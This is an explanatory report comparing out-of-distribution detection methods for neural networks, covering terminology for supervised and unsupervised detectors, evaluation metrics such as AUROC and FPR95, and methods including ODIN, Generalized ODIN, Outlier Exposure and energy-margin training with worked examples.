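# Out-of-distribution detection compared: supervised and unsupervised methods, accept-or-reject verdicts and continuous scores

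## What is out-of-distribution detection, and in what two ways do its methods differ?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input is unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. An OOD detector lets a self-driving car hand control back to its driver in an unfamiliar scene, or a food-recognition program reject a selfie instead of labeling it as a dish. Both examples come from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that dates the term to 2017.

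Such detectors are needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits. They then gave it images that were not handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its chosen digit was 92% on characters from printed typefaces and 91% on random noise, both higher than the 86% it averaged on the real digits it misclassified.

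These confidence figures come from the last step of the computation. A neural network turns an input into successive lists of numbers, its internal activations. Researchers call the activations from which the network computes its output "features". From the features the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits f₁, …, f_N into positive numbers that sum to one:

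pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The probabilities pᵢ depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves each pᵢ unchanged. Logits of 10, 5 and 4 give the leading class a probability of about 99%, and so do logits of 0, −5 and −6. An input that lends little support to any class can therefore still produce a probability near 1 for one class, as long as the other logits are much lower. The exponential worsens this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, small additions to the logits can change the output substantially.

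### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input, or normal input, comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from some other distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no formal definition of "other" in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region contains more than that share but practically none of the training distribution's probability. For example, pictures of cars are OOD relative to a collection of labelled animal pictures.

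*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser definition, in which an anomaly is any input x where the density of normal data, p(x), is at or below some small threshold. The two definitions differ on rare but genuine inputs. If the normal data are cats, then a LaPerm, an uncommon breed, is in a region of low density, and a density-based detector may well reject it. By the definition of Zhang and colleagues, that rejection is a mistake, because the LaPerm came from the cat distribution.

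Distributions can shift in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Under semantic shift, the classes change. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions and then shown a different skin condition in the clinic.

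Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift. A good classifier should handle covariate shift, so Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as medical image classification, where designers may want a model to reject anything that departs from its training data. Whether a model should reject a night-time image therefore depends on what its designers expect it to handle.

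Outliers also differ in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the normal data, while far-OOD inputs differ clearly from it. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data (small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks), Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of object photographs as near-OOD sets, after removing 1,203 images that overlapped with the known classes. Their far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to sort outliers by meaning in this way, so they grouped its outlier sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" therefore means little more than "hard for current detectors" on ImageNet, and a finding that detectors do worse on its near-OOD images partly follows from how the sets were grouped.

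### Verdicts, scores and two kinds of error

In the end somebody has to accept or reject the input. A reject function r(x) expresses this decision: r(x) = 1 means reject and r(x) = 0 means accept. Many detectors first compute a score S(x), which is higher for more unusual inputs, and then compare it with a threshold λ:

r(x) = 1 if S(x) > λ, and r(x) = 0 otherwise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's largest softmax probability as a score. Negating it gives S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ, so lower confidence produces a higher score, which marks the input as more unusual.

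A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a normal input that it rejects, and a miss is an outlier that it accepts. Suppose that a food classifier receives five photographs of food and five selfies, and that its detector gives them these invented scores:

| Score S(x) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | food | food | selfie | food | food | selfie | food | selfie | selfie | selfie |

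With a threshold of 0.40, the detector raises one false alarm (the food photograph at 0.60) and misses one selfie (at 0.15). Raising the threshold to 0.60 removes the false alarm but misses a second selfie, the one at 0.50. Lowering it to 0.10 catches all five selfies but also rejects three of the five food photographs. Some food photographs score higher than some selfies, so no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

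To compare detectors before choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers rejected against the share of normal inputs rejected at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random outlier scores as more unusual than a random normal input. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one selfie and one food photograph. The selfie at 0.15 outranks two food photographs, the selfie at 0.50 outranks four, and the other three selfies outrank all five. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

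The overconfident digit classifier is still of some use when judged by AUROC. Its confidence on printed characters averaged 92%, but its confidence on real digits tended to be higher still, so the softmax score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 85%. A probability can be a badly misleading measure of confidence and still rank inputs fairly well. AUROC also has weaknesses, chiefly that it depends only on the ranking and ignores how far apart the scores are.

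The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so a lower value is better. With only five food photographs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%. That puts the threshold at 0.60, where the detector also accepts two of the five selfies, so FPR95 is 40%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers differ in which class they call positive. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) calls normal inputs positive, which gives the meaning above, and *Catalyst* (2026), a paper on detection scores, still calibrates its threshold this way. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) calls outliers positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs the detector wrongly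 rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. On the ten inputs above, catching every selfie means rejecting three of the five food photographs, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 60%.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, along with papers that don't specify which one they use, so two FPR95 figures may not be comparable. Below, FPR95 always means the share of outliers accepted. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

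### The two distinctions

Detectors differ in the data they learn from and the type of output they return. Both distinctions date back at least to *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a widely cited survey that treats them as separate aspects of the problem.

Chandola and colleagues sorted methods first by the labels available: labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data, labelled examples of normal data only, or no labels. They regarded the first situation as uncommon because anomalies are rare, a representative set of them is even harder to obtain, and in a field such as air-traffic safety each example would be a catastrophe. They left methods for this situation out of their survey because they thought it was so similar to ordinary predictive modelling.

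They then sorted methods by output. Some techniques assign each input a score, and others assign only a label, "normal" or "anomalous". An analyst with scores can inspect the few most suspicious cases or choose a cut-off to suit the field. Labels allow only indirect control, through the method's settings. That control matters in the applications the survey covers. In network security, with millions of records, a false-alarm rate of a few percent can overwhelm the people who check the alarms, while in medicine a single miss can do serious harm.

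The terms for these distinctions vary, and authors disagree in particular over the word "supervised". In what follows, a supervised detector is one that uses examples labelled as outliers at any stage, including the tuning of its settings. Those examples are surrogate outliers: they stand in for the unknown ones that the detector will meet in use. An unsupervised detector uses no examples labelled as outliers, though it may use the class labels of normal data, such as "cat" and "dog". A crisp detector returns only accept or reject (other writers call it binary, hard or labelling), and a scoring detector returns a number. All four combinations exist:

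| | Crisp: returns accept or reject | Scoring: returns a number |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: uses examples of outliers | Classifier with a rejection class | Outlier Exposure |
| Unsupervised: uses no examples of outliers | One-class support vector machine | Maximum softmax probability |

A classifier with a rejection class, a design described by Yang and colleagues, has one extra class. Its designers train that class on surrogate outliers, and the classifier rejects any input it assigns there. A one-class support vector machine needs no class labels. It learns a boundary around the normal data and rejects whatever falls outside. Ruff and colleagues explain that learning this boundary directly takes less data than estimating the density of normal inputs everywhere. Maximum softmax probability, the score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, requires a classifier, and hence class labels, but no outliers.

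Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, starts from the same kind of classifier and trains it further on surrogate outliers, so that its probabilities for them spread more evenly over the classes. In its basic form, it uses the same score, −maxᵢ pᵢ. The two entries in the right-hand column therefore differ only in their training data, which is good evidence that the distinctions are independent. A method can also change columns while its training data stays the same. If we fix a threshold for the maximum softmax probability and report only the verdict, we get an unsupervised crisp detector.

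Anyone with a set of scores can choose a threshold and turn them into accept-or-reject verdicts, but verdicts can't be turned back into scores, because they don't show which of two rejected inputs was more unusual. Hodge and colleagues therefore ask that safety-critical systems provide at least a verdict, and ideally an uncertainty score as well. However, the distinction between verdicts and scores is less sharp than the one between supervised and unsupervised methods. A classifier with a rejection class computes a probability for that class, and a one-class support vector machine measures how far an input lies from the boundary. A user who can access these numbers has a score, so "crisp" describes a detector's output and not necessarily how it works inside.

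### Neighbouring fields with the same methods

Several research communities work on versions of this problem under other names. Yang and colleagues brought five related problems into one framework: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. They distinguish the five by whether the shift is covariate or semantic, whether the normal data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify the normal inputs, and whether it receives all the data at once or is trained first and given new inputs later.

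The differences can be small, as tests on the handwritten digits of MNIST show. A typical anomaly-detection test takes one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Novelty detection can use the same test, but its researchers tend to treat the unfamiliar inputs as material for further learning, whereas anomaly detection is often used to find faults or fraud. In open-set recognition, six digits might serve as known classes and four as unknown ones, and the system must classify the six correctly as well as detect the other four. OOD detection also involves both tasks, but its researchers usually take their outliers from entirely different datasets. Outlier detection is somewhat different because it starts with a single contaminated collection and picks out the odd items, for instance to clean a dataset before training.

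Ruff and colleagues set aside the fine distinctions that some authors draw between anomalies, outliers and novelties, because the techniques for detecting all three are essentially the same. Fields do differ in the data that researchers allow themselves to use. According to Yang and colleagues, work in open-set recognition discourages additional training data because it seeks theoretical bounds on the risk of accepting unknown classes. That rules out Outlier Exposure, even though the inputs to be detected may be the same as in other fields.

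## What does "supervised" mean in this literature?

In most of machine learning, a supervised method learns from labelled examples. The term is ambiguous in OOD detection because an example can carry two unrelated labels. A photograph may have a class label, such as "cat" or "dog", and a label that marks it as normal or as an outlier. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) discuss both kinds in *Generalized ODIN*, and use "supervision" for the label that separates normal inputs from outliers when they sum up their results. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, seem to mean class labels when they describe anomaly detection as typically unsupervised and contrast it with OOD detection, which involves labelled categories.

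Authors also disagree about how to classify a detector trained only on normal data when known outliers are then used to choose its threshold or adjust its other settings. Some call it supervised, while others group it with methods that never use outliers.

### One detector, several classifications

Papers differ in how they classify the maximum softmax probability, a score that needs class labels but no outliers. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, use outliers to set its threshold. They train a classifier on a normal dataset, choose the threshold that best separates held-out normal images from a second dataset, and test the detector on a third. They count the softmax detector as supervised because outliers determine its threshold. They treat an autoencoder the same way, although it learns to compress and reconstruct normal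 images without labels, because they also use outliers to set the threshold on its reconstruction error. Shafaei and colleagues state that they evaluated no unsupervised method, which would have to produce its accept-or-reject rule from normal data alone.

Under this definition, supervised detectors can learn very different amounts from outliers. The softmax detector uses outliers to set only a single number. Another detector in the same comparison passes the logits to a support vector machine, which learns a weight for every class partly from outliers. A plain two-class network learns all its weights from the normal images and the outliers together.

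Hodge and colleagues instead define supervised detection as requiring data already labelled as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Semi-supervised detection uses a few such labels, or data from only one of the two groups, and unsupervised detection uses no labels. By this definition, a softmax classifier trained only on normal images should count as semi-supervised, but their review lists it as supervised, probably because the classifier learns from class labels. The review doesn't apply that criterion throughout, since its unsupervised group includes an energy-based model that reinterprets a standard classifier, which also needs class labels.

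Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "supervised" in their OpenOOD benchmark and group methods mainly by what happens in training. Some methods train with outlier data, some change the training without using outliers, and post-hoc methods, such as the softmax score, leave the trained classifier as it is. Lu and colleagues likewise divide the methods that change training by whether they use OOD data.

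Such a grouping doesn't reflect whether a method was tuned with outliers. When a post-hoc method has adjustable settings, OpenOOD can search for the values that give the best AUROC on a validation set that includes outliers. When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, these outliers are 1,000 images from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs. Zhang and colleagues exclude those categories from the test but use other Tiny ImageNet categories as near-OOD test images. A post-hoc method can thus benefit from tuning on outliers that resemble the ones in its test.

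The softmax detector uses no outliers in OpenOOD, because its score has no settings to tune and AUROC requires no threshold. It does use them in the experiments of Shafaei and colleagues, so whether it is supervised depends on how someone sets it up.

### Two meanings of "semi-supervised"

Cui and Wang (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection Based on Deep Learning*, divide the field into supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised methods according to the amount of labelled data. This is the usual scheme in machine learning, but it works here only if we specify whether we mean class labels or outlier labels. A softmax classifier's training images all have class labels but no outlier labels, so it could be called either supervised or unsupervised.

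Another problem with the middle category is that authors use "semi-supervised" for two different situations. In one, the training data consist only of examples known to be normal. Ruff and colleagues call this usage "confusing terminology". They point out that people have rarely confirmed that every example in their dataset is normal. Usually they assume that most of their unlabelled data is normal, which makes the task effectively unsupervised.

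Ruff and colleagues reserve the term for a mixture of unlabelled and labelled data:

x₁, …, xₙ and (x̃₁, ỹ₁), …, (x̃ₘ, ỹₘ), where ỹ = +1 means normal and ỹ = −1 means anomalous.

Usually m is much smaller than n, because labels cost money and anomalies are rare. A factory might have long records from a machine but only a handful of confirmed failures. Outlier Exposure reverses the proportions by treating everything in a large collection, such as stock photographs, as anomalous. Ruff and colleagues still discuss it as semi-supervised, but warn that these labels are less certain, since the collection may contain some normal examples and may not represent the anomalies encountered in use.

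They are also doubtful about fully supervised anomaly detection. If the labelled anomalies represented all future ones, the task would be ordinary two-class classification. But anything that isn't normal is an anomaly, so a sample of known anomalies rarely covers every kind. In their view, the aim is still to find the boundary of the normal data, and labelled anomalies only help to place it.

Hodge and colleagues' definition of semi-supervised detection covers both situations, so an autoencoder trained on normal images can be called by all three names. It is unsupervised by Ruff and colleagues' definition, semi-supervised in most entries in the review by Hodge and colleagues, and supervised for Shafaei and colleagues once they have fitted its threshold on outliers.

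### ODIN and hidden supervision

Outliers used for tuning are easy to overlook when a method doesn't change the classifier. The best-known case is ODIN ("Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks"), which Liang and colleagues introduced as an improvement on the softmax score. It changes the computation of that score in two ways, neither of which requires retraining.

The first change is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

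pᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A high temperature brings all the probabilities close together, but it can also change which of two images has the higher maximum probability. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a picture of a dog the logits 10, 8 and 0, because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like trucks, and gives an outlier the logits 10, 6 and 6. At T = 1, the maximum probability is 88% for the dog and 96% for the outlier, so the outlier looks more normal. At T = 1,000, the figures are 33.47% and 33.42%, so the dog looks more normal.

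The order changes because the ordinary softmax depends mostly on the closest rival class, which for the dog is "cat". At a high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit, f_ŷ, and the other N − 1 logits:

U₁ = (1/(N−1)) Σ_{i≠ŷ} (f_ŷ − fᵢ)

This gap is 6 for the dog and 4 for the outlier. Liang and colleagues found that it tends to be larger for normal images. They also found that raising T beyond about 100 made little further difference, as expected once U₁ dominates.

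The second change is a small perturbation of the input. ODIN shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the probability of the predicted class:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the log-probability with respect to each pixel value. For small ε, the log-probability rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum tends to be larger for normal images than for outliers, even when both start with the same softmax score, so the perturbation widens the gap between them. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

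Liang and colleagues used outliers to choose ODIN's values for T and ε. From each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004. They kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images of the same dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and crops from Tiny ImageNet as outliers, ODIN's FPR95 was 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for the plain softmax score. But they had chosen these settings using Tiny ImageNet crops, and a user who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't choose settings that way.

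The best values varied. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best ε was 0.0018 for shrunken pictures of scenes and 0.0038 for crops from the same collection. The best temperature was 1,000 for photographs and 1 for random noise.

Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning outliers matters little. They tuned ODIN on one outlier dataset and tested it on others, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, FPR95 was 7.5% for six of the seven tuning sets, two of which were pure noise. With the seventh, which contained cropped scenes, it was 14.9%, still far below the 41% of the plain softmax score. This is fair evidence that the tuning outliers need not match the ones met in use, but it doesn't show what happens when there are no tuning outliers at all.

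### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues tested that case. They fixed T at 1,000, because earlier work had found that high temperatures generally work well, and searched for ε using only normal images. For each of six values, they added up the confidence scores of the perturbed normal images, and they kept the value with the highest total. They reasoned that a perturbation that greatly raises the scores of normal images should be enough to separate them from outliers, which respond less. This gives one ε for all outliers, and the search doesn't need class labels.

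They also redesigned the classifier. An ordinary classifier works out which class is most likely on the assumption that the input belongs to one of them. Writing d for the event that the input is in-distribution, its output is

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x)

For an outlier, both quantities on the right should be small. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, the classifier still reports a confidence of 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. Generalized ODIN imitates this division by computing each logit as fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x)/g(x), where g(x) lies between 0 and 1. Training uses only normal images and their class labels. At test time, the detector scores an image by either the largest hᵢ(x) or g(x).

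The divisor g(x) acts like a temperature that the network learns and that varies with the input. Hsu and colleagues expect it to behave somewhat like p(d | x). When an input is hard to match to its class, hᵢ(x) stays low, and training can still raise the correct logit by making g(x) smaller. They acknowledge that this is only a tendency. Without outliers, nothing forces the network to learn the two probabilities separately.

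The table gives FPR95 for four detectors that all use the same type of network. The values are converted from figures Hsu and colleagues report for the share of outliers each detector rejected.

| Normal data | Outliers | Softmax score | ODIN tuned on outliers | ODIN without outliers | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
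| CIFAR-10 | Scenes, shrunken | 43.7% | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes, shrunken | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN loses most of its advantage over the softmax score when it has no outliers for tuning. On CIFAR-100, however, it does better without them in two of the three rows. Tuning on the right outliers shouldn't make a detector worse, so something else must differ between the two sets of results. Hsu and colleagues copied the figures for tuned ODIN from another paper, which used separately trained networks. Hsu and colleagues also tried much larger perturbations than Liang and colleagues had.

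Generalized ODIN beats tuned ODIN in every row, but the shrunken images make the task look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues left these images out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the lead falls from more than 50 percentage points on the shrunken images to about 6 on house numbers. In a harder test, Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs from 173 categories and used photographs from other categories as outliers. Generalized ODIN's AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for the plain softmax score. Generalized ODIN also requires a new classifier, which in one CIFAR-100 experiment was less accurate than the standard one (75.8% against 78.5%).

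Zhang and colleagues list Generalized ODIN among the methods whose developers tuned them on test samples. That conflicts with the account of Hsu and colleagues, who report choosing ε without outliers, although they used the same normal images to choose ε and to test the result. Outliers did influence the method indirectly, because Hsu and colleagues tried three formulas for hᵢ(x) and featured the one that proved most robust in their experiments with outliers.

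### The convention used here

As defined earlier, a detector is supervised if labelled outliers help determine any part of it, whether its weights, its threshold, or a setting such as ε. Dividing the unsupervised detectors by whether they use class labels then gives nearly the same three groups as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*: methods that use OOD data, methods that use only class labels, and methods that use neither. This report uses "semi-supervised" only where a source does, and explains what the source means by it.

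The convention classifies each detector as built, so the same score can be supervised in one detector and unsupervised in another. It ignores outliers that researchers use only to measure performance or to choose between designs, as Hsu and colleagues did with their three formulas. Such comparisons have influenced almost every published detector, so counting them as supervision would leave hardly any unsupervised ones.

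| Detector | Class labels of normal data | Labelled outliers | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, threshold set on normal data | Yes | None | Unsupervised |
| Softmax score, threshold fitted on outliers | Yes | For the threshold | Supervised |
| ODIN, original version | Yes | For T and ε | Supervised |
| Generalized ODIN | Yes | None | Unsupervised |
| Autoencoder, threshold set on normal data | No | None | Unsupervised |
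| Outlier Exposure | Yes | For training | Supervised |

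## How does a detector learn from examples of outliers?

The most direct way to learn from outliers is to treat detection as ordinary two-class classification. A developer labels a set of normal inputs and surrogate outliers, then trains a network on them to output q(x), an estimate of the probability that input x is normal. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log q(x) for a normal input and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

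With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, we can work out exactly what this training produces. Write p_in(x) and p_out(x) for the densities of the normal inputs and the surrogates, and assume equal numbers of each. Inputs near x then contribute to the average loss in proportion to

−p_in(x) log q(x) − p_out(x) log(1 − q(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives p_in(x)/q(x) = p_out(x)/(1 − q(x)), so the best possible output is

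q*(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

This output depends only on the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), which is how many times more common x is among the normal data than among the surrogates. If the two classes differ in size, the ratio is multiplied by a constant, which moves the point where q* crosses 50% but doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC stays the same. The ratio can be high even when p_in(x) is tiny, as long as p_out(x) is much smaller.

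### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each input is a single number. The normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the surrogates follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The logarithm of the density ratio is

log(p_in(x)/p_out(x)) = −x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = 8 − 4x

This is zero at x = 2, so the detector rejects everything above 2. It wrongly rejects 2.3% of normal inputs and misses 2.3% of outliers that resemble the surrogates. No other rule gives a lower sum of these two error rates for these two distributions.

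A sensible detector should reject x = −6, since only about one normal value in a billion is that low. But the log-ratio there is 32, so −6 is about 80 trillion times more likely under the normal distribution than under the surrogate one, and the detector accepts it with near certainty. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because this is the correct output for the two training distributions.

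Surrogates that cover the whole range do help. Suppose we replace the earlier surrogates with numbers spread uniformly between −10 and 10. Their density is 0.05 everywhere in that range, so the ratio is 20 · p_in(x), which rises and falls with the density of normal data. The table gives q*(x), the estimated probability that x is normal, for both sets of surrogates.

| Input x | Surrogates around 4 | Uniform surrogates |
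|---|---|---|
| −6 | Almost exactly 100% | 0.00001% |
| 0 | 99.97% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The new detector rejects anything below −2.04 or above 2.04. If the outliers it meets in use do lie around 4, it is slightly worse than the first one, wrongly rejecting 4.2% of normal inputs and missing 2.5% of outliers. But it also catches outliers on the negative side.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved the general version of this result. They measure the density h(x) of normal data relative to a reference distribution, such as the uniform one, and call x anomalous if h(x) is at or below a level ρ. If the training data contain ρ artificial points from the reference distribution for every normal point, the ideal classifier accepts exactly the inputs with h(x) > ρ. The ratio of artificial to normal points therefore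 sets the boundary, and in the example above, about 9 artificial points per 100 normal ones would move it from ±2.04 to ±3.

Their result justified the already common practice of making up artificial outliers and training an ordinary classifier on them. Steinwart and colleagues also point out that many popular density estimators implicitly assume a uniform reference distribution, so a detector based on them has a model of the anomalies even without explicitly modeling outliers.

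### Why uniform noise fails for images

A uniform background works well in one dimension, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that filling such a large space would take massive numbers of noise samples. In practice, every sample looks like television static, and a network can learn to recognise static without learning anything about photographs.

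In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few passes over the data, and it detected the noise with an AUROC of 100%. But its AUROC on seven other kinds of outlier averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

Adding noise to normal images doesn't solve the problem either. When Hendrycks and colleagues used such images as surrogates, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. Supervised detectors for images therefore mostly rely on real photographs as surrogates. These cover only a small part of the space of possible images, but realistic outliers are likely to fall in that part.

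### Three training objectives

A two-class network separates normal inputs from outliers but can't tell one normal class from another, such as cats from dogs, so most supervised detectors combine outlier training with a classifier for the N normal classes. Three training objectives are common, and they are easiest to compare using two probabilities. The first, p(in | x), is the probability that input x is normal, which the two-class network estimates. The second, p(k | x, in), is the probability that x belongs to class k if it is normal.

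The simplest objective uses the rejection class described earlier as class N + 1 and trains the whole network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The ideal probability for that class is 1 − p(in | x), and for each normal class k it is p(in | x) · p(k | x, in). A developer can then score an input in two ways. One minus the probability of the rejection class gives p(in | x), while the largest probability among the normal classes gives the product

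p(in | x) · maxₖ p(k | x, in)

This product is high only if the input looks normal and clearly belongs to one class. Both scores are higher for more normal inputs, so the detector rejects inputs with low scores.

Outlier Exposure keeps the original N outputs and adds a second term to the loss:

average over normal inputs of −log p_y(x) + w · average over surrogates of −(1/N) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

The first term is the usual loss for the correct class y. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction for a surrogate x′, which is smallest when all N probabilities are equal. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.15 for a prediction that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their trained image classifiers for ten passes over the data, with w = 0.5. They chose w using a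 separate set of validation outliers and kept the test outliers out of training and tuning.

For a given input, the two terms together pull the prediction towards a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the ideal prediction is exactly this average:

pₖ(x) = p(in | x) · p(k | x, in) + (1 − p(in | x)) / N

The weight w changes only the proportion of outliers assumed in p(in | x). Outlier Exposure scores the input by the classifier's largest class probability.

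Energy-margin fine-tuning uses the logits fₖ(x) instead of the probabilities. It computes the energy, E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), which should be low for normal inputs (the next section explains energy). The developer chooses two margins, m_in < m_out, and adds two penalties to the usual classification loss. A normal input adds a penalty of (E(x) − m_in)² if its energy is above m_in, and a surrogate adds (m_out − E(x))² if its energy is below m_out. Inputs on the right side of their margin add no penalty, so the penalties don't push energies towards infinity.

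An input that could be either normal or an outlier gets pulled in both directions. Minimising the expected penalty gives

E*(x) = p(in | x) · m_in + (1 − p(in | x)) · m_out

For instance, with margins of −20 for normal inputs and −5 for outliers, an input that is normal with probability 0.8 has an ideal energy of −17. The ideal energy so defined ranks inputs exactly as p(in | x) does. Training towards it doesn't interfere with classification, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities.

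### How different are these methods?

The formulas of Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the three objectives lead to estimates of the same two quantities. The ideal rejection-class probability and the ideal energy both rank inputs in the same order as the plain two-class network. Outlier Exposure and the product score also depend on how clearly the input belongs to one class.

A thought experiment from the same paper shows that the difference can matter. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. Every coin has a common side and a national side, and only the national side identifies the country. The surrogate outliers are poker chips. The table applies the formulas to an idealised case with 20 countries.

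| Photograph | p(in \| x) | Product score | Outlier Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side of a coin | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Outlier Exposure can't separate the common side of a euro coin from a poker chip, because the correct prediction for both is uniform over the countries. The product score separates them only by a small margin. A detector that uses p(in | x) separates them easily.

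These formulas describe ideal networks, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared real ones. Their normal data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their surrogates came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million varied photographs, and were shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. They used the same type of network throughout and trained most of the detectors on the same schedule, but for the energy method they fine-tuned an ordinary classifier. The "two-class output" in the table below is an extra output on the classifier, so both tasks share all layers but the last. The first two columns of figures give the average FPR95 over seven kinds of outlier for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, none used in training. The last column gives the result for one near-OOD case.

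| Training objective | Score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class output | p(in \| x) | 19.6% | 31.9% | 77.5% |
| Two-class output | Product | 16.0% | 33.0% | 58.8% |
| Rejection class | p(in \| x) | 18.8% | 31.1% | 72.0% |
| Rejection class | Product | 16.5% | 33.3% | 55.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | Largest probability | 15.2% | 35.0% | 54.1% |
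| Energy margins | Energy | 18.6% | 35.9% | 65.6% |

The averages differ by less than five percentage points within each column, and the method that does best on CIFAR-10 is the second worst on CIFAR-100. The last column shows a clearer pattern, with scores that include class confidence accepting 54–59% of the CIFAR-100 images and the others accepting 66–78%. A detector trained on OpenImages may not identify these images as outliers, but the classifier's confidence in any one class is often low, and the product score takes this into account. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend the product score as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown.

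Sharing the layers also helped. Training the two-class detector as a separate network raised its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 19.6% to 23.5%. The two-class output can also learn from normal images without class labels. In an experiment where only 10% of the normal images had class labels, this design did better than Outlier Exposure.

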